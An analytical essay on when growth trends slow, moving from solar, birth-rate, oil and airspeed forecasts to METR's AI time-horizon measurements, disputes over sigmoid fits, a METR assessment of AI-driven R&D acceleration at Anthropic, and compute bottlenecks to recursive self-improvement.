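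The IEA wrongly expected yearly solar installations to stop growing. They kept growing, though at a lower percentage rate. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* lists the IEA's projections among the sigmoids that forecasters announced too early, but its claim that solar deployment keeps growing at the same rate every year isn't quite right. Total capacity grew by about 27% in 2025, well below the earlier 42.5%.

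In a thesis, Wagenvoort finds that solar growth is still hard to distinguish from a noisy exponential, and so can estimate only that solar has probably reached between 0.3% and 14% of its eventual level. That leaves room for three to eight more doublings. Wind power has already begun to slow, and its range of 12% to 63% is proportionally much narrower.

The IEA has again forecast a fall in solar installations. TaiyangNews' *IEA Forecasts Around 540 GW Annual Solar PV Growth By 2035* puts the agency's 2026 forecast at just over 500 gigawatts. This time the agency named causes, including slowdowns in China and the United States, according to pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025). Its earlier failures are a good reason to distrust a flat line drawn from the latest data point, but a weaker reason to dismiss a forecast based on specific policy changes. The full-year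 figures will soon test this forecast.

### Birth rates

The United Nations has repeatedly expected falling birth rates to level off. In the late twentieth century, its central projections showed fertility settling near 2.1 children per woman, which keeps a population constant in the long run when few children die. In the early 2000s, the UN lowered this figure to 1.85 for many countries. South Korea had by then been below 2.1 for about two decades. Its rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, then rose to 0.75 in 2024. Between 2017 and 2024, the UN cut its projection of world population in 2100 from 11.2 billion to 10.2 billion, partly because of lower birth rates.

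A birth rate of 2.1 children per woman would keep a population stable, but couples don't choose how many children to have in order to stabilise the population, so the figure gives no reason to expect a decline to stop there. The only certain limit was zero, which didn't help predict whether South Korea's rate would stop falling at 1.5 or 0.7.

Demographers had a better reason to expect some recovery. When women put off having children, the birth rate drops temporarily, even if they eventually have as many as their mothers did. The Czech Republic seemed to confirm this when its rate rose from 1.13 children per woman in 1999 to 1.83 in 2021, but by 2024 it had fallen below 1.4. The effect of postponement was real, but it was a poor basis for forecasting where birth rates would settle, because the number of children people wanted could also change.

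### Oil

One method of forecasting when oil production would peak gave one of the most successful predictions based on a limit, but also several failures. In 1956 M. King Hubbert, a geophysicist at Shell, used it to estimate when US production would peak. He reasoned that the area under a curve of yearly production must equal the total amount of oil ever extracted. His curve peaked around 1965 if that total was 150 billion barrels, and around 1970 if it was 200 billion. Since a third more oil delayed the peak by only about five years, a rough estimate of the total was enough to give a fairly precise date.

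US oil production peaked in 1970, at about 9.6 million barrels a day, and had fallen to about 5 million by 2008. Extrapolating the growth before 1970 would have missed both the peak and the decline. Hubbert's mechanism helped because he had a separate estimate of the ceiling, based on what geologists knew about American oilfields. Companies had been exploring the country intensively for decades, and discoveries in the mainland states had already peaked in the 1930s.

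Then production rose again. Geologists had long known that shale contained oil, but companies couldn't extract it profitably until they combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which cracks the rock with high-pressure fluid. US production passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached about 13 million barrels a day in 2024. Hubbert's ceiling applied to the oil that companies could recover with the methods and at the prices he had in mind. His peak held for nearly half a century, but anyone who treated the decline as permanent in 2008 would have been wrong within a few years.

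For the world, Hubbert assumed a total of 1,250 billion barrels of oil and predicted that production would peak in about 2000 at 12.5 billion barrels a year. Production in 2000 was more than twice that and still growing. In 1998 the geologists Colin Campbell and Jean Laherrère predicted that conventional oil production would begin to decline before 2010. Another geologist, Kenneth Deffeyes, named Thanksgiving Day 2005 as the date of the world peak. The world produced well over a tenth more oil in 2024 than in 2005.

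Campbell and Laherrère were partly right. The IEA reported in 2010 that conventional crude output had peaked in 2006, but much of the later growth in supply came from shale and other sources that their forecast didn't cover. Like the US forecast, theirs described one source of supply better than it predicted the total. Their ceiling was also harder to estimate, because much of the world was less thoroughly explored than the United States and some governments revealed little about their reserves.

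### The airspeed record

The speed record for piloted jet aircraft rose from 976 km/h in 1945 to 3,332 km/h in 1965, an average of 6.3% a year. In 1976 the American SR-71 spy plane raised it to 3,530 km/h, and nobody has broken that record since. If the earlier trend had continued, the record would have been about 6,500 km/h in 1976, and aircraft would have reached the speed of a satellite in low orbit around 2000.

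Engineers understood well before 1965 why flying much faster would be physically difficult. At three times the speed of sound, air heats the skin of an aircraft to hundreds of degrees, so Lockheed built the SR-71 largely of titanium. Much higher speeds would have required other materials and a different kind of engine. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* argues that a smart engineer could have calculated the limit of the last successful technology, and a smart economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next one.

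The engineer's part seems right, but the economist's part is easier to see in hindsight. The X-15, a rocket-powered research aircraft, carried a pilot at 7,274 km/h in 1967, so speeds far above the jet record were physically possible. As with processor clock speed, continuing the trend required another change of technology, and governments had less need to pay for one because satellites could photograph enemy territory without risking a pilot and missiles could deliver weapons faster than any bomber. A forecaster in 1965 who knew about both could reasonably have doubted that the trend would last.

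### What counts as a base rate

The cases of solar power, birth rates, oil and airspeed don't show how often trends break, because people remember them for how they turned out. The databases of Nagy, Farmer, Wagenvoort and their colleagues are much better samples, although they favour technologies that lasted. Nagy and colleagues included every suitable series they could find, but they required at least ten years of unbroken cost and production data, which products that failed after three years rarely leave. The studies also measure how far forecasts missed, not how many trends slowed within the next year or doubling. They therefore give a reasonable estimate of the error to expect when extrapolating the cost of an established technology, but they don't directly estimate how likely a trend in some other quantity, such as the number of users or the speed of a machine, is to slow over such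 a period.

Past trends can still give a forecaster a starting point. For a cost trend with twenty years of data, extending the line five years ahead is a good first guess, and only strong evidence would justify a very different one. Forty years ahead, the same line is mainly useful as the middle of a very wide range. For production or adoption, the range should include both a slowdown earlier than the exponential allows and a ceiling much higher than a fitted sigmoid suggests.

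Forecasts based on mechanisms beat extrapolation only some of the time. They did so for US oil in 1970, where the forecaster had an independent estimate of the ceiling and only had to work out when production would approach it. They did worse where forecasters had no figure for the supposed limit, as with solar power, or where the figure kept changing, as with world oil.

Experts may also be better at describing a technology than at forecasting it. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They asked experts how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, rather than what it would cost. They then looked up how fast the costs of technologies with similar ratings had fallen. When they checked the method against past costs of onshore wind and two kinds of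 solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with 83% to 100% of the actual costs. Three technologies with known outcomes are a small test, but the method uses experts' knowledge of a technology to choose which past trends to compare it with, and takes the rate of cost decline from historical data.

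## AI task lengths: an unbroken trend and the attempts to call its end

The trend people now cite most often as showing no slowdown is the growing length of the tasks that AI models can complete. It began in 2019, so it is younger than any of the cost records that Nagy and colleagues collected. Since then, the length has grown from about two seconds to as much as 27 hours, more than fifteen doublings.

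### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can do. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score each one automatically. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks, and a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. Where METR has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the rest of the procedure. Each model makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits this curve to the results:

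chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^β)

The horizon is the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% chance of success on 25-minute tasks, according to figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*. Those figures imply a β of about 0.8, and the curve gives GPT-5 roughly a one in four chance of success on an eight-hour task.

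The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models usually finish several times faster than people. The people METR hires are new to each task, so someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

METR then plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date and fits a straight line. In March 2025 the line showed that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

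### The update of November 2026

Growth has since sped up. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour.

The update also includes tasks that need judgement and no program can score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of the evaluations useful. METR still rated newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Models also did worse than people at scoring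 philosophical arguments.

Models seem to be improving at work without checkable answers, but a few grades are not enough to calculate a doubling time. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) quotes METR's Matt Putz as saying that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". The unbroken trend therefore covers tasks with checkable answers, and there is no measured trend yet for the rest. The difference may matter because developers can train models most easily on work that a program can check. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, but warned that it may not have sped up as much elsewhere.

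### A turning point on 6 June 2025

METR considers a logistic curve a poor fit to its data, partly because it has seen no sign of slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, disputed that there was no sign of slowing. They took METR's horizons for 15 models that had been among the best of their time, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve:

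horizon = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^−(a × date + b))

The best fit put the turning point at 6 June 2025, eight months before their preprint appeared.

They had some reason to suspect a slowdown. From Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 to OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, the horizon had doubled about every four months. Over the next seven months it rose only from 92 minutes to 162, a pace of one doubling in almost nine months.

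A logistic curve reaches its turning point at half its ceiling, so the date of the turning point implies a ceiling. METR measured o3, released on 16 April 2025, at 92 minutes, and xAI's Grok 4, released on 9 July, at 110 minutes. A straight line between them gives about 103 minutes on 6 June, the date of the turning point. The ceiling is twice that, or nearly three and a half hours.

This result depends heavily on fitting the curve to the horizons themselves instead of their logarithms. METR fitted its straight line to the logarithms, so a miss by a factor of two counts equally for every model. Ge and colleagues minimised the squared error in raw time, so a 10% miss on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max counts about a thousand times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-4, which had a horizon of five minutes, and about 24 million times as much as a 10% miss on GPT-2, which had a horizon of two seconds.

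The table shows how much the curve can vary as a result. It uses a logistic curve with a ceiling of 206 minutes and an inflection point on 6 June 2025, drawn through GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This curve is a reconstruction, but it should be close to the one Ge and colleagues fitted.

| Model | Measured horizon | Horizon on the curve | Miss in minutes | Miss as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2 seconds | 0.0002 seconds | 0.03 | 12,000 |
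| GPT-4 | 5 minutes | 21 seconds | 4.7 | 15 |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 83 minutes | 9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 128 minutes | 9 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 162 minutes | 162 minutes | 0 | 1 |

The curve fits the recent models well but the early ones very badly. It shows the horizon doubling every three months at the start, when the actual doubling time was about seven months. Its relative error for GPT-2 is enormous but hardly matters when errors are measured in raw minutes.

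A curve that is accurate in hours may be reasonable for estimating how many hours of work a model can do. But a slowdown is a fall in the percentage growth rate, and the early models are the best evidence of what that rate was before any slowdown. If a fit gives them almost no weight, its initial growth rate can take whatever value makes the recent models look like the upper half of a sigmoid. Even without this problem, sigmoid fits tend to put the turning point near the present.

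Ge and colleagues report a mean squared error of 27 for their sigmoid and 340 for METR's exponential, or typical misses of about 5 and 18 minutes. But METR didn't choose its line to minimise errors in minutes, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and that they tested every curve on the same data they used to fit it. A finer analysis can't settle which curve is right either. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* fitted four models to the newer version of the data. All four described the past about equally well but disagreed strongly about the future.

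### A product of sigmoids

The sigmoid was only part of the paper. Ge and colleagues also proposed an explanation of why growth might look exponential and then stop. They split a model's ability into a base, which comes mainly from more data and larger models, and reasoning, which developers began to train into models in 2024:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

The two γs are constants estimated from the data, and the reasoning term is zero for models without reasoning training. Base and reasoning each follow a sigmoid in time. Because the two are multiplied, rapid growth in reasoning can hide the levelling off of the base. In the fit to METR's results, the base reached its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to reach its own on 6 June 2026.

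They proved how a simplified version behaves. It has k technologies whose turning points come at equal intervals α, where α is at least 2:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα)

Here x is time and σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x), a logistic curve with a ceiling of 1. Up to time 0, f is between a fifth of the following exponential and the whole of it:

e^(kx) × e^(−αk(k+1)/2)

Between time 0 and the last turning point, f is roughly

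e^(−α(k − x/α)²/2)

After the last turning point, f stays between 1/4 and 1, so it can at most quadruple.

The proof works because each factor is close to an exponential before its own turning point and close to 1 afterwards, so the factors that haven't turned yet determine almost all the growth. Multiplying them adds their exponents (α + 2α + 3α and so on), which produces the square. The error from treating them as exponentials stays bounded because the corrections shrink quickly from one factor to the next.

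The growth rate is therefore roughly the number of technologies that haven't yet reached their turning points. If three technologies turn at times 4, 8 and 12, the growth rate is 3.0 at time 0, 2.0 at time 6, 1.0 at time 10 and 0.1 at time 14. On a logarithmic chart, their product becomes less steep at every turning point and never becomes steeper. A long straight line, or one that steepens as METR's has, requires new technologies to join along the way. The fitted model includes one such technology, reasoning, which enters only in 2024.

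Ge and colleagues sensibly conclude that anyone who extends METR's line is in effect predicting further breakthroughs. They think people who know the field should judge whether to expect one as large as reasoning. Similarly, the chipmakers' trend depended on one technology taking over from another.

The fits support the sigmoids less than the paper suggests. The mean squared error was 204 with sigmoids for both parts and 2,875 with exponentials. But METR's simple exponential, which is a special case of the exponential version in which reasoning contributes nothing, had an error of 340. The more flexible model did over eight times worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to success on individual tasks and then scored it on horizons. The errors therefore depend on the fitting method as well as the shape of growth.

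The two-sigmoid model and METR's exponential give nearly the same projections until about 3 July 2026, after which the two-sigmoid model levels off. Ge and colleagues call continued exponential growth plausible and say they don't aim "to establish a rigorous forecast of our own". They wanted to show how fragile the existing forecasts were. But their abstract says the turning point has already passed, so it is fair to check the ceiling this implies.

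### The ceiling and later models

One measurement had already exceeded the ceiling of three and a half hours before the preprint appeared. On 19 December 2025, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, about 40% above the ceiling, using the same version of the task suite as Ge and colleagues. The measurement was too noisy to rule the ceiling out, since its 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

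METR moved to a larger suite of tasks, version 1.1, in January 2026. On this suite, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A ceiling of three and a half hours could still hold only if the change of tasks had multiplied horizons by about 3.5, or by 1.5 using the bottom of the interval. Cotra, who works at METR, also gives evidence that doesn't depend on a fitted curve. Of 19 software engineering tasks that METR estimated would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

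The model with two sigmoids did little better. Its projection stayed close to METR's seven-month trend, which reaches about five hours by June 2026 when extended from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A sigmoid can at most double after its turning point, so with both parts past theirs, the horizon would stay below four times the June 2026 level, or about 21 hours. It would probably stop much lower because the base had less left to gain. The 27-hour horizon of November 2026 is above even the 21-hour limit, although it is for different tasks.

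METR's original seven-month trend was also too low. It gives about three and a half hours for February 2026, less than a third of Cotra's figure for Opus 4.6. Anyone who had trusted that trend over the sigmoid would have been right that growth would continue, but would have greatly underestimated it.

These misses are strong evidence against a turning point in June 2025 and a ceiling near three and a half hours. They are little evidence against a much higher ceiling, such as 500 hours, or against the conditional claim that growth will stop unless new breakthroughs arrive. Testing the conditional claim would require deciding whether 2026 brought a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. Unless people agree in advance on what counts as a breakthrough, a defender of the model can attribute any further growth to one.

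### A test that ran short of long tasks

METR's chart is evidence against a slowdown only if a slowdown would have shown up on it. For part of 2026 that was doubtful, because the best models could do most of the tasks in the test suite and only a few long tasks were left for comparing them. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

The upper end of Cotra's interval for Opus 4.6 is more than twelve times the lower end, a difference of 3.6 doublings. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that is about thirteen months of progress. That one measurement could therefore hardly have distinguished a model well ahead of the trend from one months behind it.

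Saturation also made small decisions matter more. METR (2026) found that correcting a mistake in its statistical method lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less, so the mistake had made growth look slightly faster than it was.

In January 2026, Cotra expected the longest horizon to reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. After the result for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. In November, METR reported 27 hours, much closer to her first forecast. That figure comes from harder tasks, so it doesn't show that her second forecast was wrong, but it is a reason to be cautious about revising a forecast fourfold on a measurement with such a wide interval.

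Comparing results from two versions of the task suite can create an apparent slowdown. A rise from 12 hours in February to 27 in November would mean one doubling in nearly eight months, less than half the pace METR reports. At METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, 12 hours would have grown to about 70. The simplest explanation is that the new tasks are harder for their length or that 12 hours was an overestimate. Estimating a growth rate requires testing old and new models on the same tasks.

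The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and an error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

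An error that multiplies every task length by the same factor shifts the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with task length changes the slope. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger professionals. If it had, the harder tasks would look too short, and real growth would be faster than measured. When it introduced version 1.1, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. If the estimates for long tasks were too high, real growth would be slower than measured. Faisal notes that human times in the November suite are also mostly estimates.

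Human completion times might not measure difficulty evenly, even if the times themselves were perfectly accurate. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises in proportion to the logarithm of human time. For the models, difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but rose fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If models' underlying ability had improved at a constant rate, the time horizon would have risen quickly through the 2-to-30-minute range and then more slowly. Some of the fast growth of 2024, and some of the slower growth that Ge and colleagues saw in 2025, may have come from this unevenness in the scale.

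The software around the model could also affect the trend. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement during 2025 came from coding tools such as Claude Code and Codex, and criticises METR for not testing models with them. METR's page now lists both among the tools it may choose. If people use better tools before METR does, its chart will lag behind what they can do with AI.

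Cotra wonders whether the idea of a time horizon still makes sense for work that takes weeks. Several people can't usefully share the work of debugging one error, but a project of many months usually consists of smaller pieces. If models could reliably do 80-hour tasks, and some of them could manage the others, they might be able to make steady progress on projects of any size. She thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might itself take two months. But if it works even fairly well, the time horizon could rise sharply or stop being meaningful, and neither would be a slowdown in the usual sense.

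### Naam's nine minutes

The writer and investor Ramez Naam accepts that the trend exists on METR's tasks but doubts that it applies to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he argues that tests a program can score favour tidy problems, whereas real research is messy. He compared forecasts with data OpenAI and Google published on how their own staff use AI. According to Faisal, agents at Google completed real tasks of about nine minutes 80% of the time. The equivalent length at OpenAI was 16 minutes after an adjustment.

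Naam estimated that, on METR's scale, the same models should manage tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. The gap was over 100 times for *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. He also found that OpenAI's real horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either kind of forecast implied.

METR would expect a large part of this gap. It says on its page that models do worse on messier tasks and that horizons on different kinds of valuable work probably differ by several orders of magnitude. If the gap were a constant factor of 33, real work would trail the chart by five doublings, or about a year and a half at the current pace, and the lower performance wouldn't be evidence that growth was slowing. Slower growth on real work would be a more serious objection, because the delay would keep getting longer.

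Naam's comparison establishes the lower level more firmly than it establishes slower growth. He compared the companies' figures with horizons he had converted from scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks, rather than with horizons METR had measured. For the best models on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is about the longest horizon METR itself reported in November at only 50% success.

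METR's figures suggest a smaller gap. GPT-5's 50% horizon was about 5.5 times its 80% horizon, and METR's first estimates for Opus 4.6 gave a ratio of about 14. At those ratios, a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of two to five hours. That is still many times OpenAI's figure, but far less than the 133 times Naam gives for 1 September.

The conversion may also explain much of the growth in the gap, which Faisal says has roughly tripled since June. If OpenAI's real horizon grew at all in those four months, as Naam says it did, the forecasts he used must have more than tripled. METR's trend, doubling every 3.6 months, would have grown only 2.2-fold.

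Naam's post lists and answers three objections. One is that the Epoch index may not be the ideal measure, which seems a strong objection for the reasons above. Another is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies whose data he used. That could matter for a comparison with the best models anywhere, but it can't explain the gaps of 33 and 41, because those are between each company's models and estimates for the same models.

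The remaining objection is that some of the tasks people give to AI are impossible. If a quarter of real tasks were impossible at every length, no model could succeed on more than 75% of them, and every model's 80% time horizon would be zero. If METR has checked its tasks well, its suite contains few impossible ones, because most of the tasks have been completed by at least one person.

METR's 80% horizons are also less reliable than its 50% ones. METR fits a single curve to all of a model's results, so doing better on very long tasks can lower the 80% horizon (METR, 2026). *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* puts the error in the 80% horizons at about an order of magnitude.

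A comparison at 50% success avoids some of these problems. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the report whose data Naam used, estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. That puts the 50% horizon on real work at OpenAI under three hours, roughly a tenth of the 27 hours on METR's tasks. Success varied widely by type of task. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run models.

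In March the agents had completed 23% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range. If success falls with task length about as steeply as it did for GPT-5, the rise from 23% to 46% in seven months means the horizon grew about 3.6-fold, doubling roughly every four months. That is close to METR's trend and much faster than Naam's account of growth at 80% suggests. Both could be right if agents improved more on long tasks than in their reliability on short ones. The estimate is rough because researchers may also have changed which tasks they hand over. If they gave agents harder tasks as the agents improved, the success rates would understate the progress.

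## "No observed bottlenecks" in automated AI research

The success rates at OpenAI measure how well agents do the research tasks people give them, but not how much this speeds up the next model's arrival. If better models speed up the work of building their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement, the trend could steepen. How far this could go depends on bottlenecks that may not be limiting progress yet. Much of the recent argument about them is based on a visit METR made to Anthropic in 2026.

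### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had the equivalent of two or three full-time staff working at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), these staff interviewed about fifteen employees, studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, and took no payment. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, adds that they saw scores for unreleased models but did not try those models, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests.

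In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or three times.

The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch capabilities index. Its scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa points out, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fit the data about equally well. Including models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. The index alone therefore can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

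Anthropic's estimate was close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research, but in its private report it estimated a speedup factor just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

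METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, but thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest of these factors.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a running thread that began in 2024), offers a rival explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. Anthropic's models showed no such jump until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, by about the same factor, and Anthropic's jump may come from the same change in training methods, a year later. That would explain Anthropic's faster progress without giving any reason to expect further acceleration. The explanation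 fits the public scores well, but outsiders can't weigh it against METR's reasons for crediting AI with the speedup, because Anthropic redacted them.

### Two paraphrases of one finding

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says METR found "no observed bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns" that would prevent further acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports "no obvious bottlenecks" that would prevent it over the next year. Lorica's version leaves open the possibility of a bottleneck that takes effect in two years, but a reader of Mowshowitz's could easily think METR had ruled that out.

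Neither version can mean that nothing holds the research back today. METR also reported that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers had seen "signs of life". People are therefore still a bottleneck in that work. METR's finding concerns whether anything would stop the speed-up from growing.

METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". According to Bot Mutiny, the missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it aimed to withhold information that could help other developers speed up. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

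The redactions are little evidence either way about whether a bottleneck exists. Competitors would gain from learning either how Anthropic got around a bottleneck or that there was none, so Anthropic had a reason to redact the details in both cases. The redactions do indicate that METR looked for bottlenecks, which is one of the conditions for treating the absence of signs as evidence.

Outsiders can't tell how likely METR was to find a bottleneck if there was one. Suppose someone had put the chance of a bottleneck binding within a year at 40%. If METR had a 50% chance of finding it, the fact that it found none lowers the probability to 25%. If METR had a 20% chance, the probability falls only to about 35%. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not show which figure is closer.

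### Cotra's extrapolation

The day after METR's report appeared, Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted report.

Cotra first estimates how much faster researchers must be working. AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If compute is growing no faster than before, software must account for the whole acceleration, so the pace of software progress must have more than doubled. Software now has to improve three times as fast if it used to contribute as much as compute, or two and a half times as fast if it used to contribute twice as much. Cotra uses a range of two to three.

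Better software in turn requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two are about equally important and have an elasticity of substitution of 1. Software progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. She raises this to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner.

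A tenfold increase in labour means that each researcher does ten days' work in a day. Anthropic staff's estimates of the multiplier averaged 12 in informal emoji polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculated in July that an eightfold rise in the code Anthropic merges implies that researchers' output has more than doubled, provided the code is as good as before. This is a lower bound, so it is consistent with a tenfold increase. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes even a fourfold speed-up as very unlikely for an earlier Anthropic model.

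The extrapolation then assumes that better models will speed researchers up further, which will produce better models sooner. Cotra says that the figure of ten is very uncertain and could plausibly be much higher or lower. A more important weakness is her elasticity of 1, which implies that a shortage of computing power for experiments, one of the main candidate bottlenecks, can slow research but never put a ceiling on it.

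### Computing power for experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine the two inputs like this:

effort = (γ × compute^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × labour^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, and γ sets how much compute matters relative to labour. The table gives the rise in research effort when labour grows and experimental compute stays the same, with γ at one half.

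| Increase in labour | Elasticity 0 | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 4 times | 1 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.6 |
| 100 times | 1 | 2.0 | 10 | 35 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a company that increased its labour tenfold would do research 1.8 times as fast and could reasonably report a large acceleration. But however much more labour it added, its research could never go faster than twice the original speed.

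METR's result is some evidence against an elasticity as low as 0.5, which would limit the speed-up from extra labour to 2 times. If extra labour has sped up software progress two and a half times or more, that limit is too low. But at the lower end of METR's range, overall progress has sped up only 1.3 times, which requires software progress to have sped up only about 1.5 times. Tripling the labour would achieve that at an elasticity of 0.5, so a severe compute bottleneck remains possible.

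Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over that period, and the companies shifted towards it. The estimate was 2.58, which would make labour a good replacement for compute.

They then assumed that an experiment is useful only if it is close in size to the best current models. Those models grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though chips got cheaper. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, which suggests that labour is a poor replacement for large experiments. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

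Neither estimate deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments in advance, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used the other 10%. By that estimate, experiments used nine times as much compute as final training runs, not a third as much, though the definitions may differ.

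The elasticity largely determines whether AI could improve explosively without more chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model,

increase in software quality = constant × quality^φ × effort^λ

Here φ measures how past improvements affect the next one, and λ measures the return to research effort. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion requires φ + λ to exceed 1, which Whitfill and Wu consider possible. If it is below 1, φ alone must exceed 1. Improvements would then make further improvements so much easier that human researchers could cause an explosion without AI. They find this fairly implausible.

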